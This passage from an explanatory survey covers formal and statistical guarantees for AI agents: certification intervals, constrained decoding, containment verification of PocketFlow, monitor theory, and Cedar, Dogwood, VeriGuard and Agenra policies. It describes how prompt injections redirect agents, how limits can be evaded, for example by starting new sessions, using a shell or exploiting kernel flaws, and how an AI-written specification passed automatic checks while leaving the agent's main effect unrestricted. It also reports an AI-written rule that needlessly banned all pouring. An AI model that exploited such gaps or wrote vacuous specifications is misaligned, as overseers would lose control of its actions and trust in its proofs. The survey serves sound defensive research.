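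Chaudhary and colleagues applied the method to simulated driving scenes, with 200 draws for each setting. When they asked Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads images, whether a right turn was possible, the certified range for correct answers was 78 to 88 per cent in clear weather and 3 to 10 per cent in heavy rain. They call this a critical safety failure, but the correct answer was always yes, so the model's errors were to rule out turns that were possible. More worryingly, another model, Llava, scored between 19 and 30 per cent in clear weather when asked whether it needed to stop. In one scene it reported that the road was clear when a barrier was in plain view.

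In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues extend the approach to conversations with a framework called C3LLM. They build a graph of questions that seek harmful help, linking those with similar meanings. A random path through the graph becomes a conversation, and a judge checks whether any of the model's answers is harmful. In one version, the choice of the next question depends on whether the model just refused. The resulting interval bounds the chance of a harmful conversation for paths drawn this way, and any errors by the judge carry over into it.

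Small samples limit how low a failure rate these intervals can establish. If all 200 draws are good, the 95 per cent interval still allows a failure rate of up to 1.8 per cent. At that rate, an office assistant that handled 1,000 messages a day would fail 18 times a day on average.

### A bound on the average does not bind an attacker

Suppose $D(x)$ is the probability of drawing prompt $x$, and $r(x)$ is the chance that the model responds badly to it. Sampling bounds the average risk,

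$$R = \sum_x D(x)\, r(x)$$

An attacker who can choose the prompt cares about the largest $r(x)$. This is at least as big as the average, so a proof that the average risk is high also proves that the largest is high. Wadhwa and colleagues combined BEAVER with random sampling of requests wrapped in adversarial instructions. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 42 per cent of the prompts in their email-address distribution were risky for every model they tested.

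A proof that the average risk $R$ is low guarantees little about any single prompt $x$. It implies only that $r(x) \le R / D(x)$, where $r(x)$ is the prompt's risk and $D(x)$ is its chance of being drawn. If $R$ is at most 0.02 and $D(x)$ is one in 10,000, the upper limit on the prompt's risk is 200, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Adding known attacks to the distribution makes the test more relevant, but an attacker may use a new one.

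*C-SafeGen* (2026) adds a safety filter to text generation, and its bound on risk similarly depends on a set of calibration examples. The bound holds with high probability, but there is no reason for it to hold if users send inputs unlike those examples.

Worst-case bounds also exist but tend to be weak. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts from $p$, the lowest probability that any single turn of a conversation is safe. The simple bound for $k$ turns is $p^k$, so a model that is at least 99 per cent safe at each turn is guaranteed only a 37 per cent chance of staying safe over 100 turns. The paper tightens this bound by assuming some structure in how conversations develop, so the tighter guarantee depends on that structure.

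Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that statistical certification gives the "strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments". Moon and Varshney (2026) agree in *Containment Verification* that methods acting on the AI model itself give at most a guarantee over a distribution, and they look for universal guarantees in the software around the model. One such guarantee concerns the form of the output.

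### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding restricts which tokens the sampler can pick. The developer writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines the permitted outputs. Before each pick, the decoder works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and samples from them.

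The guarantee follows by induction. The empty text can be extended into a permitted output, and at each step the decoder allows only tokens that keep this true. It allows the end-of-text token only when the text is already a permitted output. So every finished output belongs to the grammar, whatever the prompt or the network's weights. A response that hits a length limit, however, may stop partway through a valid output. The guarantee also holds only if the decoder is correct and stays in place, and Wadhwa and colleagues point out that anyone who has a model's weights can remove such restrictions.

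For the office assistant, the grammar might require every payment request to contain a supplier from the approved list, an invoice number and a whole-number amount from 1 to 500. Such a grammar is a convenient way to produce typed actions. A prompt injection could not make the assistant name a supplier outside the list or enter text in place of the amount. But it could lead the assistant to request 480 for a forged or already paid invoice, because that request fits the grammar. The grammar also applies to each request separately, so the monitor must still enforce the overall limit.

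Masking can make a decision worse. Suppose a model processing an invoice assigns probability 0.97 to tokens that begin a refusal, 0.02 to one supplier and 0.01 to another. If the grammar has no form for refusing, the decoder removes the refusal tokens and rescales the other probabilities, so the assistant requests a payment to the first supplier with probability 2/3 or to the second with probability 1/3. A sensible grammar would include a "do nothing" action, but the method doesn't require one.

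Free text has the same weakness. The grammar can force an email to have a recipient from the directory, a subject and a body, but the body can still falsely claim that a payment went out yesterday. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) found a similar gap with a statistical method that lets a model decline to answer when it is unsure. The method could certify output in JSON, a standard data format, without the model ever declining. On a set of open factual questions it could certify nothing, even with a permitted error rate of 20 per cent.

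## How can a proof hold whatever the AI model does?

A grammar can guarantee that each of the office assistant's requests has a valid form, but the AI model still chooses which valid request to make, and nobody can predict that choice in every case. A proof about the surrounding software doesn't depend on that choice. It assumes the AI model may return any typed action at every step, and shows that the software never turns the resulting sequence of actions into a forbidden effect.

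### The payment limit under arbitrary actions

In this example, the assistant can take only four kinds of action: read a file, fetch a page, send an email, and $\text{pay}(x)$, where $x$ is a non-negative number. The program around the AI model keeps a running total of payments, *spent*, and carries out $\text{pay}(x)$ only if $\text{spent} + x \le 500$.

Let $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$ be any sequence of actions, and let $s_i$ be the value of *spent* just before action $a_i$. At the start $s_0 = 0$. Now suppose $s_i \le 500$ and consider each thing that $a_i$ could be:

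- If $a_i$ reads, fetches or sends, then $s_{i+1} = s_i$.
- If $a_i = \text{pay}(x)$ and $s_i + x \le 500$, then $s_{i+1} = s_i + x \le 500$.
- If $a_i = \text{pay}(x)$ and $s_i + x > 500$, the program rejects it, so $s_{i+1} = s_i$.

In every case $s_{i+1} \le 500$, so *spent* never exceeds 500.

The proof covers any sequence of actions, so it holds however the AI model chooses them. The model might probe the limit, learn from each rejection and change its strategy, but the run still produces a sequence that the proof covers. The same is true if the model samples at random, because any given set of random draws leads to one sequence. The proof needs no change if the owner replaces the model.

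Adding a new form of action, however, means proving a new case. The type of $x$ also matters, because a negative payment, such as a refund, would allow more spending.

### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney turn this idea into a general method called containment verification. They treat the AI model as an unconstrained oracle, assuming only that it is a function that takes the history so far and returns some typed action. They call this "havoc oracle semantics" because "havoc" in program verification means an arbitrary choice of value.

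Their policies concern boundary events, the effects that the surrounding software (the containment layer) produces in the outside world, such as a file read or a tool call. In each step, the oracle issues an action $a$, the layer emits an event $e$, and the layer's state changes from $s$ to $s'$. A policy is a condition $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ that every step must meet, so it limits both what the layer does and what it records. For the office assistant, it could require that if $e$ is a transfer of $x$, then $x \ge 0$, $s' = s + x$ and $s' \le 500$. A rejected action emits an event that has no effect.

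The method uses two formal models. The abstract model is simple enough to reason about, while the operational model follows the structure of the code. For payments, the abstract model might keep a single total and the operational model a list of all transfers. Their states correspond when the total equals the sum of the list. A refinement proof shows that the two models start in corresponding states, and that every step the operational model can take matches an abstract step with the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding new state.

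Suppose that when the code retries a transfer of 300 after a network error, a bug stops it from adding the transfer to the list. The sum of the list stays at 0 while the abstract total rises to 300. The states no longer correspond, so the refinement proof fails at that step.

The soundness theorem has two assumptions:

1. The abstract model obeys its policy for every sequence of actions.
2. The operational model refines the abstract one, and whenever an abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the matching operational step obeys the operational policy.

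It follows that the operational model obeys its policy at every step, for every oracle. The proof takes any run of the operational model and gives the same actions to the abstract model. By refinement, each operational step has a matching abstract step. The abstract steps all obey the abstract policy by assumption 1, and the operational steps obey the operational policy by assumption 2. Moon and Varshney checked the argument in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

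### Effect exclusivity

The theorem is about the operational model. Applying it to the deployed program requires assuming effect exclusivity, which means that the agent can affect anything outside only through the verified layer. This is complete mediation again, but as an assumption that someone must establish by other means. Moon and Varshney list things that would break this assumption, including direct calls to Python functions, open access to files or the network, operating system kernel flaws and hardware faults. Their formal model also leaves out concurrency, so it would not cover two payments that arrive together.

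The trusted computing base also includes the policy, the definitions of "corresponding", Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that converts the AI model's raw text into a typed action. The proof only requires the conversion code to produce some valid action. If the code misreads a request for 50 as a request for 480, the assistant may pay the wrong amount, but total payments still cannot exceed 500.

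Moon and Varshney argue that the guarantee does not weaken as AI models become more capable, because its conditions concern ordinary deterministic code. This argument holds for the theorem but is less convincing for effect exclusivity, since a more capable agent would be better at finding an unknown kernel flaw. The proof still rules out one large class of attacks, because no choice of typed actions can break the policy by itself.

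### PocketFlow and the empty specification

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, an open framework of about 100 lines for building agents. A developer describes an agent as a graph. Each node performs a step and returns an action, and the action's label determines which node runs next. Moon and Varshney verified the loop that moves between nodes, for an interface with four forms of action. The policy allowed reads only inside one workspace folder, calls only to tools on an approved list, and no more than a set number of steps. To their knowledge, nobody had verified an agent framework by deductive proof before.

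Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the reasoning and wrote the specifications, formal models and proofs. A weak specification is more worrying than an incorrect proof, because Dafny rejects incorrect proofs. An AI model that has read the code may write a specification that only describes what the code does, and the code will satisfy it even if the code is unsafe. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the step that wrote the safety property, a measure they call an information barrier.

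They also required each specification to pass three checks before the final verification:

- It had to parse and pass Dafny's type checker within 30 seconds.
- When they stripped the invariant down to almost nothing and emptied the proofs, verification had to fail.
- When an AI model inserted a plausible error into the proof file, verification had to fail.

The four test runs covered two workflows, a file-reading agent and an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions, each with and without the barrier. Every path through the workflows passed all the checks, and Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Runs without the barrier used 25 to 56 per cent more than those with it, because the AI model also had to read the code.

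One of these successful proofs was partly empty. The document agent's main effect was to add a document's identifier to a list of documents read, which it was supposed to do only for approved documents. But the specification template had fields only for tool calls and approved tools, and none for documents.

With the barrier in place, the AI model recorded document reads in the tool-call field. The field's name was odd for this use, but the property "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" still restricted which documents the agent could read. Without the barrier, the AI model could see that the workflow had no tool-call list, so it left the field empty at every step. The property was then vacuous, meaning it was true only because there were no recorded tool calls to check, and it did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

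The three checks missed this because they tested the invariant the proof relies on, not whether each part of the safety property applied to anything. Moon and Varshney propose another check that would require some reachable state to contain an entry in every list the property mentions. For the office assistant, this would mean finding at least one run in which a payment goes through.

The finding shows that a proof can pass automatic checks designed to detect weak specifications and still leave the agent's most important effect unrestricted. It comes from a single workflow, so it doesn't show how often AI-written specifications have this problem.

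### Why a shell empties the guarantee

A shell is a tool that runs whatever command it receives. Suppose the office assistant gets a fifth form of action, $\text{run}(c)$, where $c$ can be any text. The proof of the payment limit hardly changes, because $\text{run}(c)$ leaves *spent* as it was in the formal model, so *spent* still never exceeds 500. But a real command could contact the bank and make a transfer without going through $\text{pay}(x)$. Effect exclusivity is then false, and the theorem about *spent* no longer limits the money that leaves the account.

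The owner could instead define the effect as "a command ran" and write a policy about which commands to allow. The decision to allow a command, with all its effects, would then be based on its text, and no filter can always recognise from a program's text what it will do. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) describe an approximate filter for an agent that writes Python. It searches the source code for both a web address outside an approved list and an instruction that prints or writes the result. They acknowledge that following the data through the program would be more accurate, but consider the simpler check sufficient as an initial safeguard.

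A sandbox can still limit what the command reaches, but the guarantee then comes from the sandbox, and the typed interface adds little.

For this reason, Moon and Varshney think the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow an interface the framework's developer exposes. Leaving out a tool also limits what the agent can do for its user. PocketFlow is a favourable case because it has only four forms of action, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for a framework with dozens of tools.

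### What a monitor can enforce

Some policies are out of reach even with a narrow interface and complete mediation. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy. Such a monitor knows only what has happened so far in the current run. It does not know what the program would do next, or what it would have done with different inputs. Schneider showed that this restricts the policies it can enforce:

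- The policy must judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- If a run violates the policy at some point, no later step can make it acceptable. The program might stop at that point, so the monitor cannot allow a violation in the hope that something will repair it.
- Every violation must show after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, so a monitor that can only stop a program enforces only safety properties.

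One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program must not send a message after reading a file. A monitor can enforce this with two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything, and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. From then on it allows every step except sending.

Access control is also a safety property, because a program violates it as soon as it attempts a forbidden operation. Information flow is not a safety property, because whether one of the office assistant's mails reveals a secret depends partly on what the assistant would have written if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one of those runs. In practice, monitors prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading. That rule is far too strict for the office assistant, which could never write to a supplier after opening an invoice.

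Whether availability is a safety property depends on how the policy defines it. "Nobody waits forever" is not a safety property, because any finite wait might still end. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds" is one, but a monitor that can only stop the program can't enforce it, because stopping the program doesn't serve the person waiting. Basin et al. (2012) handle such cases by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

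The containment layer rejects an action and lets the agent continue, whereas Schneider's monitor ends the run. Schneider notes that his result is materially the same if the monitor instead replaces an unacceptable step with an acceptable one. Later work on "edit automata" proved that monitors with more freedom to edit the sequence, by inserting actions and suppressing attempted ones, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

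For example, suppose every payment must have an entry in a ledger, and the office assistant usually pays first and writes the entry afterwards. A monitor that can only stop the assistant must block any payment made before its entry, because the assistant might halt after paying and never write it. A monitor that can edit actions could hold the payment until the assistant writes the entry and then release both, or it could write the entry itself. Holding the payment works only if the assistant can continue without the payment's result, such as a confirmation number.

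These monitors still can't guarantee that an arbitrary AI model does useful work. A proof that allows any sequence of actions must cover the case where the model never requests a payment. The property "the assistant eventually pays every valid invoice" could therefore hold only if the monitor made the missing payments itself.

### How much do other systems prove?

AgentSpec is a language for rules that a monitor applies while an agent runs. In *VeriGuard* (2025), Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues use a program verifier on the code that decides whether to allow an action. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, analyse the graph of an agent's workflow before it runs. All of these systems use formal methods to constrain agents, but their proofs cover different things:

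| System | What the proof covers | What only tests cover |
|---|---|---|
| Containment verification | Every sequence of typed actions, in the operational model | Whether the compiled Python behaves like that model |
| AgentSpec | Nothing: the rules have a precise meaning, but there is no safety theorem | Whether the rules catch dangerous actions |
| VeriGuard | The policy code meets its stated conditions | Whether an AI model gives that code the right facts |
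| Agentproof | Every path through the extracted graph | Whether the graph matches the real workflow |

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, one rule runs before a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the family, and if so asks the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent or carry out a fixed action. A rule can also ask the AI model to reconsider, but then the outcome depends on the model again.

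Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky requests in 25 categories, using rules they had written from the benchmark's descriptions of those risks. They report that the rules caught over 90 per cent of unsafe executions. By their counts, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333 of them (79 per cent). The figure rises to 91 per cent without two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the requested flaw. Results also varied by category, and the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs in the category for side-channel vulnerabilities.

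For an agent that controls a robotic arm, the rules prevented every hazardous task in the test, but the agent completed 54 per cent of safe tasks, down from 59 per cent. Checking a condition took a few milliseconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did less well, catching 87 per cent of the risky code. One of them, meant to prevent dangerous spills, banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

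VeriGuard does contain a real proof. An AI model turns a request in ordinary language into a Python policy function, along with conditions that should hold before and after the function runs. The verifier Nagini then tries to prove that if the first set of conditions holds, so does the second. For the payment limit, it might prove that for any values of $\text{spent}$ and $\text{amount}$, the function returns "allow" only when $\text{spent} + \text{amount} \le 500$.

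The weak point in VeriGuard is that an AI model reads the agent's request and fills in the function's arguments while the agent runs. If the model reads 480 as 48, the verified function may approve a payment that breaks the limit. PocketFlow's conversion code could make the same mistake, but its layer pays the same number it checks, whereas VeriGuard's agent can pay a different number from the one the function checks. The model's output can also include details missing from the text. In an example in VeriGuard's own prompt, the text names a recipient only as "Dona Jhonson", but the sample output gives an email address for her.

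An AI model also writes the conditions. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the verification is therefore sound only if the user checks that the conditions express what the user wanted.

In Miculicich and colleagues' main test, attacks such as prompt injection succeeded between 50 and 64 per cent of the time on average against four undefended AI models. VeriGuard reduced this to 0 for all four, as did a much simpler defence that asked an AI model whether each action complied with the policy. Agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard than with the simpler defence (85 per cent against 68 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4). When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attacks' success rate reached 0 before they added formal verification, so the benchmark can't show how much security the proof adds.

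They also compared ways of responding to a violation. Ending the whole task stopped every attack, but the agent completed nothing. Telling the agent about the violation and letting it plan again raised completion to 62 per cent, but 12 per cent of attacks succeeded because nothing forced the agent to comply. Warning the agent and also blocking the suspicious tool call worked best, with no successful attacks and 63 per cent of tasks completed.

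Agentproof extracts a graph from workflows written in four popular agent frameworks. Nodes represent steps such as an AI model call, a tool call or a human approval, and edges show which steps can follow each one. The analysis treats every edge as possible, so its result holds whichever branch the AI model chooses. To check that no payment can avoid human approval, it removes all the approval nodes and searches for a path from the start to the payment. If it finds one, that path shows the developer how a payment could avoid approval.

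For rules about order, such as the ban on sending after reading, Agentproof tracks the current node together with the state of the rule. Because it examines the whole graph in advance, it can also find problems that Schneider's monitors can't, such as a loop with no path to an exit. Each analysis took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

The proof is reliable only if the graph is accurate. For one framework, the extractor identifies human approval steps partly by their names, so a badly named step could count as an approval. The basic check only tests whether the graph contains a human step anywhere, and checking every path is optional. Some frameworks can also change the graph during a run, and the result may then no longer hold.

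Xavier and colleagues built 18 workflows to test the tool. Of these, 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent failed a rule requiring human approval. They caution that these figures show what the tool can detect and do not estimate how common such faults are in practice. They have not tested whether an attacker could design a harmful workflow that passes every check.

A graph also shows little if one node can do many things. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026) requires every step to perform at most one outside operation, such as one database query or one call to an AI model. Before the run, a compiler checks that each workflow lists the resources it needs, that its loops have limits and that every branch can be reached. These checks cover the declared workflow, so a separate program has to enforce the declarations while the agent runs. If the agent can reach a tool without going through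 that program, the compiler's guarantees do not cover its use of that tool.

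## How are permissions written down and checked?

The oldest formal notation for a monitor's policy is the table in Anderson's report, now called the access matrix. Let $S$ be a set of subjects (users and programs), $O$ a set of objects (files, mailboxes, tools) and $R$ a set of rights, such as read or send. For each subject $s$ and object $o$, the matrix holds a set $M[s,o] \subseteq R$. The monitor lets $s$ use right $r$ on $o$ only if $r \in M[s,o]$.

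The office assistant's row contains "read" for the invoice folder and the mailbox, "fetch" for eight hosts, and little else. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, a program should have only the rights its job requires, which is a reason to keep the row short. Whether a row meets this principle is hard to check mechanically. An owner can compare the row with a log of the rights the assistant has used, but the assistant may need an unused right for next month's work.

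### Roles, attributes and tokens

A company with 1,000 users and programs and 100,000 files would need a matrix of 100 million cells, so nobody fills it in by hand. Role-based access control assigns rights to roles, such as "invoice clerk", and roles to users and programs. Attribute-based access control replaces the cells with a condition, such as "during office hours, agents in the finance department may read files marked as invoices". Such a rule also covers files created later, but anyone who can mark a file as an invoice can let the assistant read it.

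A system can store the access matrix by column, by attaching to each file a list of who may use it, or by row, as capability tokens. A capability token is an unforgeable reference that grants its holder specified rights.

Tokens help with the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Suppose the office assistant also helps with payroll, and a supplier's email asks it to attach the payroll file. The file's access list allows the assistant to read it, so the check passes. With tokens, the surrounding program could start each supplier task with a token for the invoice folder alone, so the assistant could not open the payroll file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, treats prompt injection as a variant of this problem, because the agent acts on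 text from an untrusted source with the user's authority.

### Can a right ever leak?

If the matrix never changes, you can check who has a right by looking at its cells. But users share files and programs start other programs, and both change the matrix. In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman asked whether an algorithm could tell in advance if a right could ever appear in a cell that didn't already have it.

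A protection system can be described as a starting matrix of rights and a finite list of commands. Each command tests whether certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, it enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command for sharing a file might test that subject $s$ owns file $f$ and then enter "read" in $M[s',f]$, the cell that holds another subject's rights to the file. The system leaks a right if some sequence of commands enters it in a cell that lacked it.

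Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide this for every protection system. The proof imitates a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time:

1. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, $s_1, s_2, \dots$, and the right "own" in $M[s_i, s_{i+1}]$ records that two squares are neighbours.
2. A right in $M[s_i,s_i]$ stands for the symbol on square $i$. If the machine is at that square, a further right in the same cell stands for the machine's internal state.
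3. Each instruction becomes a command. Take the instruction "in state $q$, on reading $X$, write $Y$, move left and enter state $p$". Its command tests that $M[s,s']$ contains "own" and that $M[s',s']$ contains $q$ and $X$. It then replaces $q$ and $X$ with $Y$ and enters $p$ in $M[s,s]$.
4. When the machine runs off the end of the used tape, a command creates another subject.
5. The right that stands for the halting state therefore appears in the matrix if and only if the machine halts.

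No algorithm can detect every possible leak, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. As with Rice's theorem, the question of whether a leak is possible can still be answered for some systems. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that the question is decidable if each command performs only one operation, but such a command can't create a file and also make its creator the owner. The question is also decidable if no command creates anything, though the computation may be enormous.

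The take-grant model, which Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder analysed in the same period, restricts the commands more usefully. It represents permissions as a graph. A subject with "take" over another can copy any right the other holds, and a subject with "grant" over another can pass on any right of its own. Subjects can also create new nodes and give up rights. If take and grant links run only between subjects, one subject can obtain another's right to a file exactly when a chain of these links joins them. The direction of the links doesn't matter, because two neighbours can pass a right through a newly created node. A program can search for such a chain in time proportional to the size of the graph.

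Suppose the office assistant can grant rights to a research helper, and a payroll agent can take rights from the same helper. The graph connects the two agents, so the assistant could acquire the payroll agent's rights even though nobody gave it access to payroll. The analysis assumes that everyone along the chain cooperates. This assumption is pessimistic for human employees but sensible for AI agents that the same prompt injection might redirect.

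An owner can also avoid the question by giving agents no command that changes permissions. In *Agenra*, for example, the agent can propose tool calls but can't alter the policy or issue approvals.

### Asking a solver for a forbidden request

Even a fixed policy may allow more than its author noticed. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. AWS uses Cedar in a gateway between an agent and its remote tools, which blocks every call that the policy doesn't allow.

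The office assistant's mail rules might look like this in Cedar:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"sendMail", resource)
when { resource.inDirectory || context.isReply };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"sendMail", resource)
when { resource.isExternal && context.hasAttachment };
```

The owner wants every email to go to an address in the company's directory. The policy's author also allowed replies (`||` means "or") because some suppliers write first, and hoped the forbid rule would keep documents inside the company. A tester who tries to send a stranger an invoice as an attachment is refused, so the policy appears to work.

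To analyse it, a program translates the rules into logic. Let $d$ mean that the recipient is in the directory, $r$ that the mail is a reply, $e$ that the recipient is external and $a$ that there is an attachment. The policy allows a mail when

$$(d \lor r) \land \lnot(e \land a)$$

The program then uses an SMT solver to check whether this can be true while $d$ is false. The solver finds a case where $r$ and $e$ are true and $d$ and $a$ are false. This is a reply to an outside address with no attachment, and the assistant could paste the invoice into the body. To create this case, an attacker would only have to write to the assistant first.

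If the author deletes `|| context.isReply`, the solver must make $d \land \lnot(e \land a) \land \lnot d$ true. This is impossible, so the property holds for every request. A person could list the 16 combinations of these four conditions by hand, but an SMT solver can also handle amounts, dates and text, which have too many possible values to list.

The same technique compares two versions of a policy by searching for a request that the new version allows and the old one refuses. AWS's Zelkova, which John Backes and colleagues described in 2018, translates the policies that control access to AWS accounts into SMT formulas and compares them this way. For example, it can check whether a policy lets the public read a company's stored files.

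The solver's answer is reliable only if the logical translation matches the policy language. Joseph Cutler and colleagues, who presented Cedar's design in a 2024 paper, left out features such as loops so that the solver would not miss a request the policy allows or report one the policy refuses. The analysis still assumes that facts such as directory membership are correct.

Cutler and colleagues also wrote a formal model of Cedar in Lean, a proof assistant, and proved, among other properties, that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. But the engine that makes the decisions is a separate program, written in Rust. Engineers rigorously test that it matches the model, according to AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023). For Cedar, the two pieces of evidence Anderson asked for are therefore proofs about the model and test results for the implementation.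 The engine is fast enough to check every call. In AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*, application developers report that a decision typically takes less than a millisecond.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can't keep the office assistant's running total. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier tool calls and their results. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes operators that check whether an event happened within a given period, count its occurrences, count distinct values, or add up amounts. All four are shorthand for formulas in a temporal logic, which expresses the order and timing of events.

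Whoever writes such a rule has to choose which events to add up. AWS gives the example of an agent with a limit of $5,000 that requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up responses, no transfer has finished when the requests arrive, so the total is 0 and all three go through. If one word of the policy is changed so that it adds up requests, the third takes the total to $6,000 and Dogwood blocks it. *Agenra* is similarly cautious. It deducts from a permission's budget before the tool runs and does not restore the amount if the tool fails, so a payment that fails because of a network error still uses up part of the budget.

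Policies that depend on past events are also harder to analyze. Cedar's automated reasoning tools don't support Dogwood's temporal conditions, and AWS says this is why it made Dogwood a separate language. Before each decision, an interpreter evaluates the temporal condition against the record of events and passes the result to Cedar as an ordinary fact. In principle, a solver could let that fact take any value. The analysis would then be sound, but it would report violations that no real history could produce.

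AWS offers Dogwood rules in its AgentCore service. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition there can look back at most 24 hours and count only events from the current session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts a new count. An owner who wants "no more than 500 in total" can therefore only write "no more than 500 per session in any 24 hours". If the agent could choose its own session identifier, it could avoid the limit by starting new sessions.

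Changing a rule ends the open sessions, because their histories no longer match the current policy. Ending them avoids decisions based on inconsistent records, but it also resets the totals, so an assistant that had already paid 400 could pay another 500 after the change.

The open-source version of the interpreter is for testing the language, not for production use. Anyone who builds on Dogwood has to authenticate events, protect timestamps and store the history reliably themselves. AWS plans to add rules about what must eventually happen. By Schneider's result, a monitor that can only refuse actions could not enforce these rules.

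### How a wider permission can block work

A running total is one example of authority that an agent uses up. *Agenra* studies what happens when owners revise such permissions and finds that allowing more can also prevent legitimate work.

Suppose an agent should delete files A and B once each. Its policy is an ordered list in which permission 1 covers one deletion of B and permission 2 covers one deletion of A. For each call, the monitor uses the first permission on the list that matches and isn't used up. The owner then widens permission 1 to cover either file:

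| Calls in order | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Delete B, then A | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete A, then B | Allowed | The monitor blocks the deletion of B |
| Delete A twice | The monitor blocks the repeat | Allowed |

After the change, deleting A uses up permission 1, and permission 2 doesn't cover B. But permission 2 allows the agent to delete A again. Testing each deletion separately would not reveal either problem, nor would a test run that deletes B first.

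A better rule for choosing which permission to use can't fully solve this, because no rule can choose correctly every time without knowing what the agent will request next. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the agent first asks for A. If the monitor uses up the A-or-B permission, a later request for B fails, and if it uses up the other, a later request for C fails. Adam Barth and John Mitchell proved a result of this kind for digital media licences in 2006.

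*Agenra* therefore checks each revision before the owner installs it. It looks for a relation between the usage counters under the old and new policies that meets two conditions. First, the starting counters must be related. Second, whenever the old policy allows a call from related counters, the new policy must also be able to allow it in a way that leaves the counters related. By induction, every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed remains possible. Raising a limit or adding a permission at the end of the list always meets these conditions. For some other changes, a Python program proposes a relation and Lean checks it.

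This shows only that old workflows still work. Appending another permission to delete A to the list preserves every workflow, but it also lets the agent delete A twice. The owner needs a separate safety check to catch that.

The researchers tested the method on 51 revisions they had written. It certified all 21 that preserved the required workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. Each check took about a tenth of a second. The researchers caution that the set isn't a representative sample of real changes. They also certified a real change to Dyad, an open-source program for building apps, which doubled a free quota from five messages to ten. But Dyad refunds failed messages and resets its quota over time, and the formal model does neither, so the result covers only successful messages sent one after another within one quota period.

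Progent, which Tianneng Shi and colleagues first released in 2025, also analyses policy changes. Its rules concern tools and their arguments, and it classifies a change as narrowing or expanding what the agent may do. An owner could use this to let narrower policies take effect automatically while reviewing every expansion. In the deletion example, comparing single requests would correctly show an expansion, but it would not show that deleting A and then B no longer works. *Agenra* can detect this loss because it tracks the remaining quota from call to call.

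### What Agenra proves, and what it trusts

*Agenra*'s policies give each task two lists of permissions, one from the user and one from the application, and an effect is allowed only if both lists permit it. If the user allows two emails and the application allows one, the agent can send only one. A policy can also require a recipient's address to come from a particular directory lookup. If a repeated lookup returns a different address, the monitor withdraws the permission for the rest of the task.

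A compiled Lean program makes these decisions while the agent runs, so many of the proofs are about the same functions that decide real calls. They show that both lists cover each permitted effect and that no counter exceeds its limit. The trusted computing base still includes the Python code that translates policies and runs tools, the Lean compiler and the tools' own behaviour. For tasks of three to five calls, the Lean version took 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds in total, roughly twice as long as a Python version.

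If no certificate applies to a revision, *Agenra* searches all runs up to a chosen length for a forbidden run and a useful one. If it finds neither, it reports the result as vacuous instead of safe. Moon and Varshney's PocketFlow proofs lacked such a check. However, the number of cases grows quickly with run length, a problem known as state explosion. For an agent with six tools, the search examined 66,575 cases in under a second for runs of up to six events, and 12.3 million cases in 154 seconds for runs of up to eight.

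In trials with real AI models, the proofs made no measurable difference to security. Without a guard, the open model Qwen sent a private report in 15 of 20 attacked tasks. *Agenra* reduced this to 0, and so did a simple guard the researchers wrote by hand. Under attack, Qwen completed only 5 of the 20 tasks, with or without a guard.

When the researchers later replayed the recorded calls, *Agenra*'s policy would have allowed five messages whose text came from the wrong source. The handwritten guard refused all five. The verified core had applied its policy correctly, but the policy had no rule about where a message's text should come from, so the researchers added one.

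### Strands Box and the code it must trust

A monitor can apply a policy to an agent that has a shell by checking what each program does as it runs. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* presents Rex, which runs scripts in a small language with no built-in access to the computer. A script can reach the computer only through operations that Rex provides, and a Cedar policy must allow each one.

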